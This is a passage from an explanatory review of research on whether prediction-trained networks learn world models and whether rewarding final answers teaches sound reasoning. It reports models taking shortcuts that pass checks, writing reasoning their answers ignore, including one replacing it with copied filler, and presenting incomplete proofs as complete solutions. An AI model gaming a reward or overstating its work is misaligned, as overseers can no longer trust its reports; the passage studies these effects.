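Li and colleagues therefore took a game in progress, chose one square, and adjusted the network's activity until the probe decoded a different colour there. They had to repeat the adjustment in successive layers, because later layers would otherwise partly restore the original board. Then they let the network finish its calculation. If the network used its internal representation of the board, its predictions should match the legal moves on the altered board.

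When the researchers altered the board encoded in the network's activity, its predictions changed to match. For an altered board with N legal moves, they compared the network's top N predictions with those moves and counted both wrong inclusions and omissions as errors. Over 1,000 cases the network averaged 0.12 errors, whereas its original predictions would have averaged 2.68. In another 1,000 cases, with boards that no legal game could reach, it averaged 0.06. No training game could have contained those positions, so the network must have been applying something like the rules to whatever board its activity encoded.

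*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, by Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), found that the network represents the board in a simpler form than this suggested. It tracks whether each piece is "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, rather than black or white. A linear probe for "mine" and "yours" classified 99.6 per cent of squares correctly, while one for black and white never got above 75 per cent. The colour probe did worse because "mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, so finding a piece's colour requires combining whose piece it is with whose turn it is in a way that no weighted sum can. Tracking "mine" and "yours" also suits the task, because the rule for a legal move is then the same for both players.

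This made interventions much easier. If x is the network's activity and d is the direction that stands for "mine" on a certain square, then

x′ = x + αd

changes that disc's owner, where α sets the size of the push. This simple addition left an average of 0.10 errors. Pushing in the "empty" direction erased a disc, with only 0.02 errors. The earlier linear probes had failed because the researchers looked for the wrong categories, so a failed probe is weak evidence that a network lacks some information.

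The network's internal board does not fully explain its moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often computed the right moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable. Late in a game, few squares are empty and many of them are legal moves, so simpler rules may be enough. Changing this internal board still changed the late moves, which suggests that the network runs several mechanisms side by side.

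The Othello work shows that a predictor can learn more than which symbols tend to follow which. It answers Bender and Koller less directly, because the moves of an Othello game completely determine the board, whereas most text leaves out much about its subject, and because a random move is not an attempt to communicate anything.

### Good directions from a bad map

A network could predict almost perfectly and still have a poor grasp of what it predicts. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, studied worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. They proved that if a model always gives every legal next step a positive probability and every illegal one zero, it can generate all the legal sequences and no others. This follows because a sequence is legal only if each of its steps is. The result is a precise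 version of Sutskever's claim, but it requires exact prediction, and nothing similar holds for models that only come close.

Their counterexample is a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of one seventh has no information about the board. But any move it could make is legal in more than 99 per cent of positions, because a column is unavailable only when it is full.

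A better test uses longer continuations. In a world of this kind, two histories that lead to the same state allow exactly the same continuations. Histories that lead to different states differ in at least one continuation, though the difference may appear only many steps later. Vafa and colleagues test for both properties with two measures. *Compression* is the share of cases in which a model treats two routes to the same state alike, and *distinction* measures whether it separates different states by the right continuations.

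These tests were applied to three networks trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "east". The first network was trained only on shortest routes, the second on routes that were shortest after street lengths were randomly changed to imitate traffic, and the third on random wandering. All three learned to give valid directions for new pairs of starts and destinations, and 97 per cent of the first network's routes were the shortest possible. A linear probe could read the taxi's current intersection from each network more than 90 per cent of the time.

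The researchers then tested whether the network could handle detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the turn it chose with a random legal one. They then checked whether it still found a valid route to the destination.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid, no detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
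| Shortest with traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random wandering | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The training sequences of shortest routes average about 40 symbols, so a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn would affect roughly a third of journeys. The fall from 99 to 69 per cent therefore suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a journey fail, whereas a driver with a map would have found another route.

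Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map that best fitted 6,400 routes from the network trained on wandering. They kept to the true map wherever they could, but still had to add streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. When they added random errors to true routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the false streets were not just the result of occasional mistakes.

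The design of the tests explains some of the low scores. The tests count a turn as accepted only if the network gives it a probability above 1 per cent, and a network trained on shortest routes should give legal but wasteful turns less than that. The compression test is also strict, because one disagreement in 30 sampled continuations counts as a failure. Test design explains the poor results with detours less well.

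Two of the Othello networks performed very differently on the same tests. Li and colleagues had trained a second one on about 112,000 championship games. The network trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression and produced legal games at least 96 per cent of the time at every rate of detours. The championship network scored 0.00, and with 10 per cent random detours only 5 per cent of its games were legal. Good players avoid most legal moves, so their games show much less of what the rules allow. The championship network also had far fewer games to learn from, which alone might explain the difference. In the taxi experiment, though, variety seems to have mattered more than quantity, because the network trained on routes with traffic had ten times as many sequences as the one trained on plain shortest routes and handled detours no better.

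Large language models of that period showed a similar gap on puzzles about who sits where in a row of three. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues. But it often judged a further statement possible after one set of clues and impossible after an equivalent set, so it scored 0.21 on compression, which measures this kind of consistency.

### The inductive bias probe

These tests look at what a model does on the task it was trained for. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) instead tests how a model learns new tasks. A physicist who knows Newton's laws needs very few observations to master a new problem about planets, because the laws rule out most possible answers. Similarly, a network that has learned a world model should generalise from a few examples in a way that fits that model.

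Their *inductive bias probe* needs a proposed world model, which assigns a state φ(x) to every input x. Take a counter that moves along a line of five positions, starting at position 1, with "R" for a step right and "L" for a step left. The histories "R" and "RRL" both end at position 2, so they have the same state. The procedure is then:

1. Invent a task by giving each state a label of 0 or 1 at random.
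2. Train a copy of the network briefly on 100 examples of the task.
3. Record the copy's answers on other inputs.
4. Repeat with 100 invented tasks, starting from the original network each time.
5. Compare the answers for many pairs of inputs.

If a copy learns that "R" has the label 1, and the network's learning is organised around positions, it should also give 1 for "RRL". There is no right answer for a position that was missing from the examples, so the method looks at which inputs receive matching answers, not at accuracy. Writing m(x) for the copy's answer, the two measures are

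respecting states = P(m(x) = m(x′)) when φ(x) = φ(x′)

distinguishing states = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′)) when φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)

where P is the probability over tasks and pairs. A network that gave every input the same answer would do perfectly on the first and fail the second. The researchers rescaled both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

The networks tested had several designs, including the LSTM and Mamba-2, which carry a running memory from one symbol to the next. After training on prediction, the next move that every network rated most likely was always legal on the line and was legal more than 99 per cent of the time in Othello.

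| Network | Line: respects | Line: distinguishes | Othello: respects | Othello: distinguishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained to predict | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, trained to predict | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2, trained to predict | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Learning to predict Othello moves made the transformer no better at respecting boards and worse at distinguishing them. Vafa and colleagues found a likely reason. The transformer scored 0.63 at distinguishing boards with different legal moves, but only 0.46 at distinguishing different boards with the same legal moves. When they trained another network to report the whole board, it often reported a wrong board with exactly the right legal moves. The networks seem to have learned mainly what the score depended on, which was the next legal move.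 Similarly, the agents with only immediate goals in Richens and colleagues' theorem did not need to know how likely any outcome was.

This is hard to reconcile with the interventions, which showed a network using the board. The two methods may be measuring different things. A network can compute the state of the board to find legal moves, yet not use it when briefly trained on 100 arbitrary labels. Vafa and colleagues also trained networks to judge which colour had more discs. The transformer that had already learned to predict moves reached 95.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 75.4 per cent for one without that earlier training. This supports that explanation, since what the transformer had learned about the game evidently helped somewhat with a new question about the board.

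### Orbits without gravity

The same researchers gave prediction a more famous test. In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler described the orbits of the planets as ellipses, which let astronomers predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force,

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also covers cases where Kepler's ellipses fail. A spacecraft that fires its engine leaves its ellipse but still obeys the law.

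Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each represented as a list of positions. It predicted the next positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variation that a prediction accounts for) above 0.9999. But the inductive bias probe, adapted to continuous quantities, showed that the network did not generalise according to the planets' masses, velocities and relative positions, because it gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

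The researchers then trained the network further to output the force on a planet. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so nobody could work out the size of the force from positions alone. The researchers therefore included two true forces from each test orbit in the training data, which left only the effect of distance to infer. They then applied symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to the network's outputs. The best formula was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) for one sample of solar systems and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) for another. All five samples gave different formulas, and none resembled Newton's. The researchers also tested a very simple method that had the true states and copied the forces from the most similar ones. Symbolic regression on its outputs found the correct law every time.

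The experiment shows that excellent prediction of orbits did not give this network a usable notion of force, even with direct training on forces. The formulas shouldn't be read as beliefs about gravity, because symbolic regression always returns a formula, and if the forces are badly wrong it will fit the errors.

A smaller test gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions in five solar systems and a few of the forces, without labeling the forces as such. Most of their predictions of the remaining forces were poor, although all three models had been trained on plenty of physics. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a later interview with Patel, Sutskever made the broader complaint that models "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people".

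### From Kepler to Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the failure to design choices that have little to do with physics. They simplified the problem so that every planet orbits an identical star, and made three changes.

Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and represented each interval by an arbitrary symbol. The network therefore had to learn from the data that interval 3,500 is next to interval 3,501. Liu and colleagues examined the trained network and found that it had only partly done so. The best linear readout of position from its symbols had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. A network that cannot measure distances accurately has little hope of finding a law about them. In small experiments on simple waves, the shortfall followed

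1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of intervals and D the number of training symbols. Doubling the number of intervals thus takes more than twice as much data to get an equally good map. The simplest remedy is to give the network the coordinates as numbers.

Networks that use numbers have a different problem. When they predict a long path from their own earlier predictions, small errors build up, and the simulated planet may fall into the sun or fly away. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training, so the network learned to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, networks that used numbers did better than networks that used symbols at every dataset size.

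Even then, the network used the 100 positions it could see to fit an ellipse, and did not find Newton's law. Linear probes could read the ellipse's dimensions from the network's activity almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). So the researchers let the network see only the last two positions. The probes could then read the force with an R² of about 0.999, but the ellipse's dimensions with only about 0.9.

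The equations explain why two positions are enough. Over a short interval Δt,

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where r is the planet's position and a its acceleration. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. The only thing left to work out is the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. Two positions are too few to pin down an ellipse reliably when they contain noise, but they suffice for this sum.

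The two networks had the same task, data and loss, but the one with the long window learned to encode ellipses and the one with the short window learned to encode forces. Which capacity training produced depended on the network's inductive bias, set here by how many earlier points it could use. The long-window network made better predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. Choosing the network with the best score would therefore not have selected the one that encoded Newton's forces.

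It is less clear how much the network discovered for itself. A window of exactly two positions builds in the fact that the law concerns acceleration, which was a large part of what Newton had to find out. Liu and colleagues present the short window as a mild assumption that the future depends only on the immediate past. Their evidence also comes only from probes, and they had to know about force to look for it. They did not alter the network's representation of force to see whether the planet's path changed, whereas the Othello researchers did alter the represented board. They speculate that a network that has found the mechanism should cope with situations far outside its training.

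### When the training text gives away the answer

Prediction can also fail to teach a capacity because the training text makes the capacity unnecessary. During training, a language model predicts each word from the actual earlier words in the text, even if it would have written different ones, a practice called *teacher forcing*. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed a simple planning task to show how teacher forcing can hide a model's failure to learn a capacity.

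The model receives a shuffled list of links between numbered points. The links form several separate paths leading out from one starting point, and the model has to write out the path that ends at a given goal. Suppose one path runs 7, 12, 40, 63 and another runs 7, 31, 5, 88, and the goal is 88. An easy method is to start at 88, trace the links back to 7, and then reverse that path.

Training rewards an even easier method. When the model has to predict 5, the true text already shows 31, so the model only needs to look up the link that begins with 31. The same method gives every later point, so only the first step, from 7 to 31, requires planning. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this method the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues.

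Once the model has learned the cheat, only that first step of the answer can still train it to plan, and it does so poorly. The backward method takes several operations in a row, and a mistake in any of them makes the final result useless, so the model gets no credit for the operations it got right. If the method took five operations and each had ten candidates, there would be 100,000 combinations, and training would not show which were nearly right. Without the cheat, the later points of the path would have provided that information, since each is the result of a shorter chain of operations.

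The researchers trained transformers and Mamba networks on 200,000 of these puzzles until the networks got every training answer right. On new puzzles of the same shape, the networks succeeded about as often as random guessing would, half the time with two paths and a fifth of the time with five. They must have memorised the first steps of the training puzzles. As a check, the researchers gave them a randomly chosen first step, and on most types of puzzle the networks followed that path to its end nearly every time, whether or not it led to the goal.

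This is a different problem from the small errors that are commonly said to accumulate as a model writes. A model with that weakness might still predict the right next word at almost every point, but the networks in this experiment never learned the first step. Limits on what such networks can represent could not explain the failure either, because even small ones trained from scratch learned to write the path backwards from the goal.

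Another remedy was to hide the true earlier points during training and make the network predict the whole path from the links alone. This worked on some of the easier puzzles, and the network learned the points nearest the goal first, as it would if it were working backwards. On most puzzles, it could not fit even the training data. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also notes that the method worked inconsistently, but still counts the successes as evidence against teacher forcing. *The Factorization Curse* (2024), which studies how the choice of tokens to predict affects learning, reports a training method that solved a version of the task completely, while two others got about half the answers right. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) used the Manhattan taxi routes to test whether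 a related method, predicting several tokens at once, gives networks a more coherent map.

The same cheat is possible with the detective novel. An author usually decides who did it before planting the first clue, so writing the early chapters well takes planning. But during training a model is given the author's clues, regardless of what it would have written, so it can learn to name the criminal from them without learning how to plant them. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that something similar happens with stories whose ending depends on an earlier backstory, and they expect models trained this way to write arbitrary conflicts with forced resolutions. They did not test this.

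Their result also depends on where the working appears. Other researchers have shown that tasks with many steps can become learnable by next-token prediction if the training text sets out the steps before the answer. In the path puzzle, the model has to begin its answer before it has written the working it needs, which is the backward path. If it could write that path first, each step would be easy. But most training text leaves out its author's rough work, so developers have to get models to produce their own and then decide what to reward.

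## Whether rewarding final answers produces sound reasoning

The path puzzle becomes easy for a model that can trace the path backwards in writing before it answers. Developers usually train models to reason in writing like this with reinforcement learning. The model writes some reasoning and then an answer. The reward depends only on the answer, which a program checks by comparing it with a key or, if it is code, by running tests. Training still changes the reasoning, and researchers disagree about whether it becomes sounder or just leads to the right answer more often.

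### How a reward for answers changes the reasoning

For each question, the model writes a group of G responses. Each response gets a reward r of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 otherwise. A popular version of the method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then compares every response with the rest of its group. The *advantage* of response i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where μ is the group's mean reward and σ is the standard deviation. Suppose that one of four responses is correct. Then μ = 0.25 and σ = √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.43, so the correct response has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. With three correct responses out of four, the advantages would be +0.58 and −1.73, so GRPO reacts most strongly to whatever is unusual in the group.

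The training program then moves the parameters in the direction

(1/G) Σ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | q)

where π(yᵢ | q) is the probability that the model gives to response yᵢ after question q. The logarithm of that probability is a sum with one term for each token, and Aᵢ multiplies the whole sum. The step therefore pushes up the probability of everything in the correct response, including detours and even a mistake that a later mistake cancelled out. It pushes down everything in the wrong responses, including any good steps before the error.

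Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that this crude method still improves reasoning. Let p be the share of responses whose reasoning is sound, meaning accurate and complete. Let α be the probability that sound reasoning leads to the right answer, and β the same probability for unsound reasoning. In a large group, the average advantages are

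sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

unsound reasoning: −p(α − β)/σ

If sound reasoning succeeds more often than unsound reasoning (α > β), the average advantage is positive for sound reasoning and negative for unsound reasoning, so training makes sound reasoning more common. Suppose a fifth of responses use sound reasoning, which succeeds 90 per cent of the time, while unsound reasoning succeeds 10 per cent of the time. Then 26 per cent of responses earn the reward, and the average advantage is +1.46 for sound reasoning and −0.36 for unsound reasoning. But about three in ten rewarded responses contain unsound reasoning, and training reinforces each of these as strongly as a rewarded response with sound reasoning.

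Wen and colleagues call the assumption that α exceeds β "logical coherence", and expect it to hold because base models have learned from so much text. They accept that it can fail, for instance when a bias from earlier training happens to produce right answers. Even when it holds, training can still reinforce particular bad habits. The average advantage of any way of reasoning is its success rate minus μ, divided by σ, so training reinforces any habit that succeeds more often than the model's current average. In the example above, a flawed trick that works half the time would have an average advantage of +0.55, even though unsound reasoning as a whole is becoming less common. Training would begin to penalise the trick once the model's average passed 50 per cent, but would never penalise a trick that always worked.

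### More attempts for the base model

The model that reinforcement learning starts from, called the *base model*, may already be able to reason soundly but rarely do so. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving the base model more attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model gets right at least once in k tries. A model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries.

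With one try per problem, the models trained by rewarding final answers did much better than the base models, but with tens or hundreds of tries the base models overtook them in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On a benchmark called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 tries. In another run, the share of training problems solved in one try rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved at least once in 256 tries fell. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made solutions the base models could already produce more frequent and lost some rare ones, without adding any new kind of reasoning. Training on reasoning written by a stronger model raised the results at every number of tries.

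Wen and colleagues reply that with enough tries, a base model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. In the AIME, an American mathematics competition, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 per cent of the time. They therefore proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts a problem as solved only if at least one of K responses has both the right answer and a sound chain of thought (CoT), the model's written reasoning. There were too many responses for people to read, so a model with 8 billion parameters judged each one several times, and the researchers checked some of the hardest cases by hand.

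By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with rewards for final answers stayed clearly ahead of its base model on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, at up to 1,024 tries. The 2025 problems are better evidence because they appeared after the base model's training data ended. The difference was small on two easier benchmarks, and there was no improvement on Minerva.

Lucky guesses do not explain everything that Yue and colleagues found. A program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck, yet the base models overtook the trained ones at programming too. Yue and colleagues also read the reasoning behind the rarest correct answers. Of the 25 school-level problems that a base model answered correctly in fewer than 5 per cent of its attempts, 24 had at least one sound solution. On similarly hard AIME problems, the figure was five out of six for the base model and four out of six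 for the trained model.

Wen and colleagues' own training run also suggests a limit to the improvement. The share of correct answers with sound reasoning began to rise almost immediately. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of those correct answers still came with flawed reasoning. This may be because the advantage formula gives every response an advantage of zero when all the responses in a group are correct, so the update no longer favours those with sound reasoning.

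### Whether training adds new skills

On ordinary problems, nobody can be sure what a base model has already learned from its training text. Researchers have therefore invented skills and taught them to models in a known order. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues first taught a model functions that transform strings. They then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined functions, and the model learned to handle new combinations, including longer ones than it had practised. The skill carried over to a different task whose basic steps the model already knew. Next-token training on the same data had neither effect. In a post about this work, they add that practising the functions one at a time did not teach the model to combine them. They also argue that Yue and colleagues' conclusion holds only for tasks that the base model already does well.

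By contrast, *Select and Improve* (2026) reports no improvement at combining skills unless the model had already seen some combinations. *OMEGA* (2025) reports accuracy near zero on most mathematics problems that needed a new strategy.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers an explanation that fits both sets of results. The task used two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit (with 9 followed by 0). Applying them in that order to 41852 gives 18524, then 48524. Three small models learned to do each operation almost perfectly on its own. Qu then showed them 0, 100 or 300 examples of sequences mixing the two operations before reinforcement learning began. The table shows how often a single attempt at a new sequence succeeded before and after reinforcement learning.

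| Model | No examples | 100 examples | 300 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% → 0% | 6% → 45% | 75% → 99% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% → 48% | 55% → 98% | 96% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% → 0% | 5% → 31% | 19% → 87% |

Knowing both operations was not enough for the two Qwen models. Gemma, which also scored zero at first, had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries, and training apparently built on those few successes. They matter because of the group formula. When every response in a group fails, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. If a model has one chance in a thousand of solving a problem, more than 99 per cent of groups of eight will contain no correct response.

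Cai and colleagues identified problems at the edge of a model's ability, showed it a stronger model's reasoning on about twenty of them, and then continued training it with rewards for answers. After three rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 points higher than the base models', whereas ordinary training had lowered it by 0.5 points. So the limit that Yue and colleagues found applies when a model learns only from its own attempts, but a few examples from a stronger model can raise it.

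A theorem about parity shows how rewards can build on rare successes. The parity of a list of bits is odd if the list contains an odd number of 1s. Changing any one bit changes the answer, so knowing most of the bits doesn't help. Keeping a running parity makes each step easy. For 1, 0, 1, 1, the running values are 1, 1, 0, 1, so the parity is odd. In *How reinforcement learning after next-token prediction facilitates learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues studied models whose training text contained many short answers and a few long ones that showed the working. Next-token prediction alone needed extreme amounts of data or computation to learn the task. Adding reinforcement learning made the task manageable, and the models' responses grew longer.

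Suppose, as a simplification, that long responses are always right and short ones are right half the time. Keeping only the correct responses then doubles the odds of a long one. Starting from one long response in ten, six rounds of this would raise the share to 88 per cent. The reward therefore favours responses that work the answer out, even though it depends only on the final bit. Tsilivis and colleagues proved that, for a simplified linear model, the combined method learns parity efficiently as long as the share of long demonstrations is not exponentially small in d. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites a more general result that, in some settings, learning from answers alone is harder than learning from corrected steps by only a factor that grows polynomially with the length of the reasoning.

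In some experiments, models improved even when the reward was inaccurate or when they trained on a single example, which suggested that the reward hardly matters. In Wen and colleagues' formula, a random reward makes α equal to β, so on average it cannot favour sound reasoning. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage or Method?*, found that many of these effects appear only when the base model already has a high pass@k on the task. On harder tasks, inaccurate rewards and single-example training taught the models little, while ordinary rewards still worked. A model that improves under a poor reward could probably already do the task.

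### An experiment that checked every step

Most of these experiments do not show whether the reasoning was valid. Qu's reward, for instance, required every intermediate string to be right as well as the last one. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) rewarded only the final answer (in the correct format). The researchers could still check each step because they had written all the rules.

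The rules replace short strings with single letters, such as "dff" with "b". A small transformer first learned to apply single rules in both directions. It then had to reduce a long string to the one letter it came from, using at most 256 tokens. Applying one rule at a time took too many tokens on the harder problems, so the model needed shortcuts. Some shortcuts are valid because they combine rules. For example, if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", then "bae" can be replaced directly with "a". Other shortcuts break the rules but might still end at the right letter.

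On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 tries each. After reinforcement learning, the model could reliably solve such problems within 16 tries. Early in training, it mostly applied single rules. Valid shortcuts became common only after about 5,000 rounds of training and became more common than single rules at around 12,500. The model reused the same shortcuts across problems, and invalid steps stayed rare.

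The researchers also tried a simpler method, which trained the model to imitate its own successful responses. That model took many more invalid steps, because it copied whatever those responses contained. GRPO also learns from the failures. Suppose four of eight responses succeed, so each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1, and an invalid step appears in two of the successes and three of the failures. Imitation will copy the step from half of its examples. GRPO raises the step's probability for the two successes and lowers it for the three failures, which leaves the step slightly less likely than before.

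Rewarding answers produced sound reasoning here because invalid steps led to failure more often than valid ones, which is the reason Wen and colleagues give. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar growth in valid shortcuts when they trained Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, to simplify logical circuits.

### Reasoning that the answer does not depend on

Wen and colleagues' assumption fails if the model doesn't use the reasoning it writes. If its answer is fixed beforehand, it will be right equally often whether or not the reasoning is sound. Then α equals β, and the reward does nothing to keep the reasoning sound. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, found that this is common in small models.

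They mainly studied Qwen2.5-3B, which has about 3 billion parameters. They trained it by rewarding its answers on 40 tasks, including sorting words, rotating grids of numbers, simple geometry and small sudokus. They measured its reasoning in two ways before and after training.

The first measure, *causal importance of reasoning* (CIR), is about whether the model uses its reasoning. The researchers cut the reasoning off after k tokens and make the model answer at once. They compare p_k, the probability it then gives to its eventual answer, with p_T, the probability after all T tokens:

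CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the model already gives its answer a very high probability after a few words, CIR is close to zero.

The second measure, *sufficiency of reasoning* (SR), assesses whether someone else could follow the reasoning. The researchers delete the answer from the text and tell another model, GPT-4o-mini, to follow the remaining steps, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't.

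During training, CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. On 18 tasks, CIR ended below 0.1, meaning the model had in effect chosen its answer before it began to reason. On a task about rearranging grids of numbers, accuracy could rise while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan. In an extra experiment, a Llama model ended up replacing its reasoning on one kind of number puzzle with the words "reasoning process here", copied from its instructions.

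Both measures reliably improved only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. SR fell on 63 per cent of the other tasks. Yu and colleagues suspected that the model could do many of the tasks without written reasoning, so they trained it again to give its answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, answering immediately worked about as well as reasoning first, and scored 5 points higher on average. On tasks where at least one measure had ended high, the model that reasoned scored 18 points higher. Rewarding answers seems to preserve reasoning where the model needs it to get the answer, and to let it get worse elsewhere.

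A further test on the hardest problems of a standard mathematics benchmark fits this explanation. Accuracy rose by 45 points, from 11 to 56 per cent, while CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. A gain of 50 points in accuracy is therefore not a sharp boundary.

But reasoning can be important and easy to follow and still be wrong. One of the published responses from this test finds the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ 3 − |x|. The region is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5), and its area is 4.5. The trained model treated it as a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, which also gives 4.5. A checker that grades only the final answer would give this response full marks.

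Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. For the first, they chose eight tasks on which both measures had been close to zero. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model to imitate a few worked explanations by OpenAI's o3-mini. Without explanations, CIR ended at about 0.05 and SR below 0.1. With 64 explanations, they ended at about 0.4 and 0.65. With larger sets of explanations, final accuracy rose from about 30 per cent to between 50 and 63 per cent.

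The second remedy rewards the quality of the reasoning directly, by adding CIR or SR to the reward for a right answer. Rewarding either measure generally raised both, and accuracy stayed about the same. This method needs no expert explanations, but it gives the model no new information about the task, so it did not reliably help where the model started with almost no success.

Like any stand-in for understanding, SR can be exploited once it is used as a reward. A model could raise its SR simply by repeating the question in its reasoning. The researchers checked for this by deleting paraphrases of the question as well as the answer, and the improvement remained. This check doesn't rule out other ways of exploiting SR, and the training runs were short.

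All the models in this study were small (1.5 to 7 billion parameters) and could write at most 1,024 tokens of reasoning. In the 7-billion-parameter model, SR improved on more of the tasks. Results for the largest models are hard to predict. These models work on problems too hard to solve without writing anything down, which should keep their written reasoning important, but they can also do more of the work internally.

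### From answers to proofs

Mathematics offers a large-scale test, because graders of proofs mark the reasoning itself. By early 2025, models trained largely on checkable answers did about as well as the best human contestants in competitions that ask only for a number. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, gave such models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which require full proofs. Four experts with olympiad experience marked the solutions out of 42.

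The best of eleven models, a version of DeepSeek-R1 from that May, averaged 12.6. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini scored between 8 and 10.3, and the other seven scored 2 or less. The models calculated well but often skipped essential steps or called them trivial. They almost always presented their attempts as complete solutions, whereas human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem.

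Petrov and colleagues traced some of the faults to training on answers. Developers tell models to put the final answer in a box so that a program can find it, and many models boxed even the results of proofs. The model QwQ correctly worked out that the answer to one problem was "all even numbers", but then boxed the number 2. Models also tended to assert that a pattern found in a few small cases always held. This is poor reasoning in a proof, but it often gives the right number when only the final number is graded, so rewarding answers would reinforce it.

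Proof-writing then improved quickly. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, where graders also mark complete written solutions, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each earned 35 of the 42 points in 2025. A year later, a model from the Chinese company RedNote became the first AI system to earn all 42 (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). ABC Color (2026) reported in *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* that a system from Huawei also got full marks.

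The later scores show that the weakness Petrov and colleagues found was not a lasting limit of language models. But they do not show that rewarding answers was enough to remove it, because developers had also begun to reward proofs. One way to do this is to have the model write proofs in a formal language such as Lean, so that a program can check every step. Google DeepMind trained its AlphaProof system this way for the 2024 olympiad. The reward still depends only on whether the checker accepts the result, but the result now includes all the reasoning, so a proof with a gap gets no reward.

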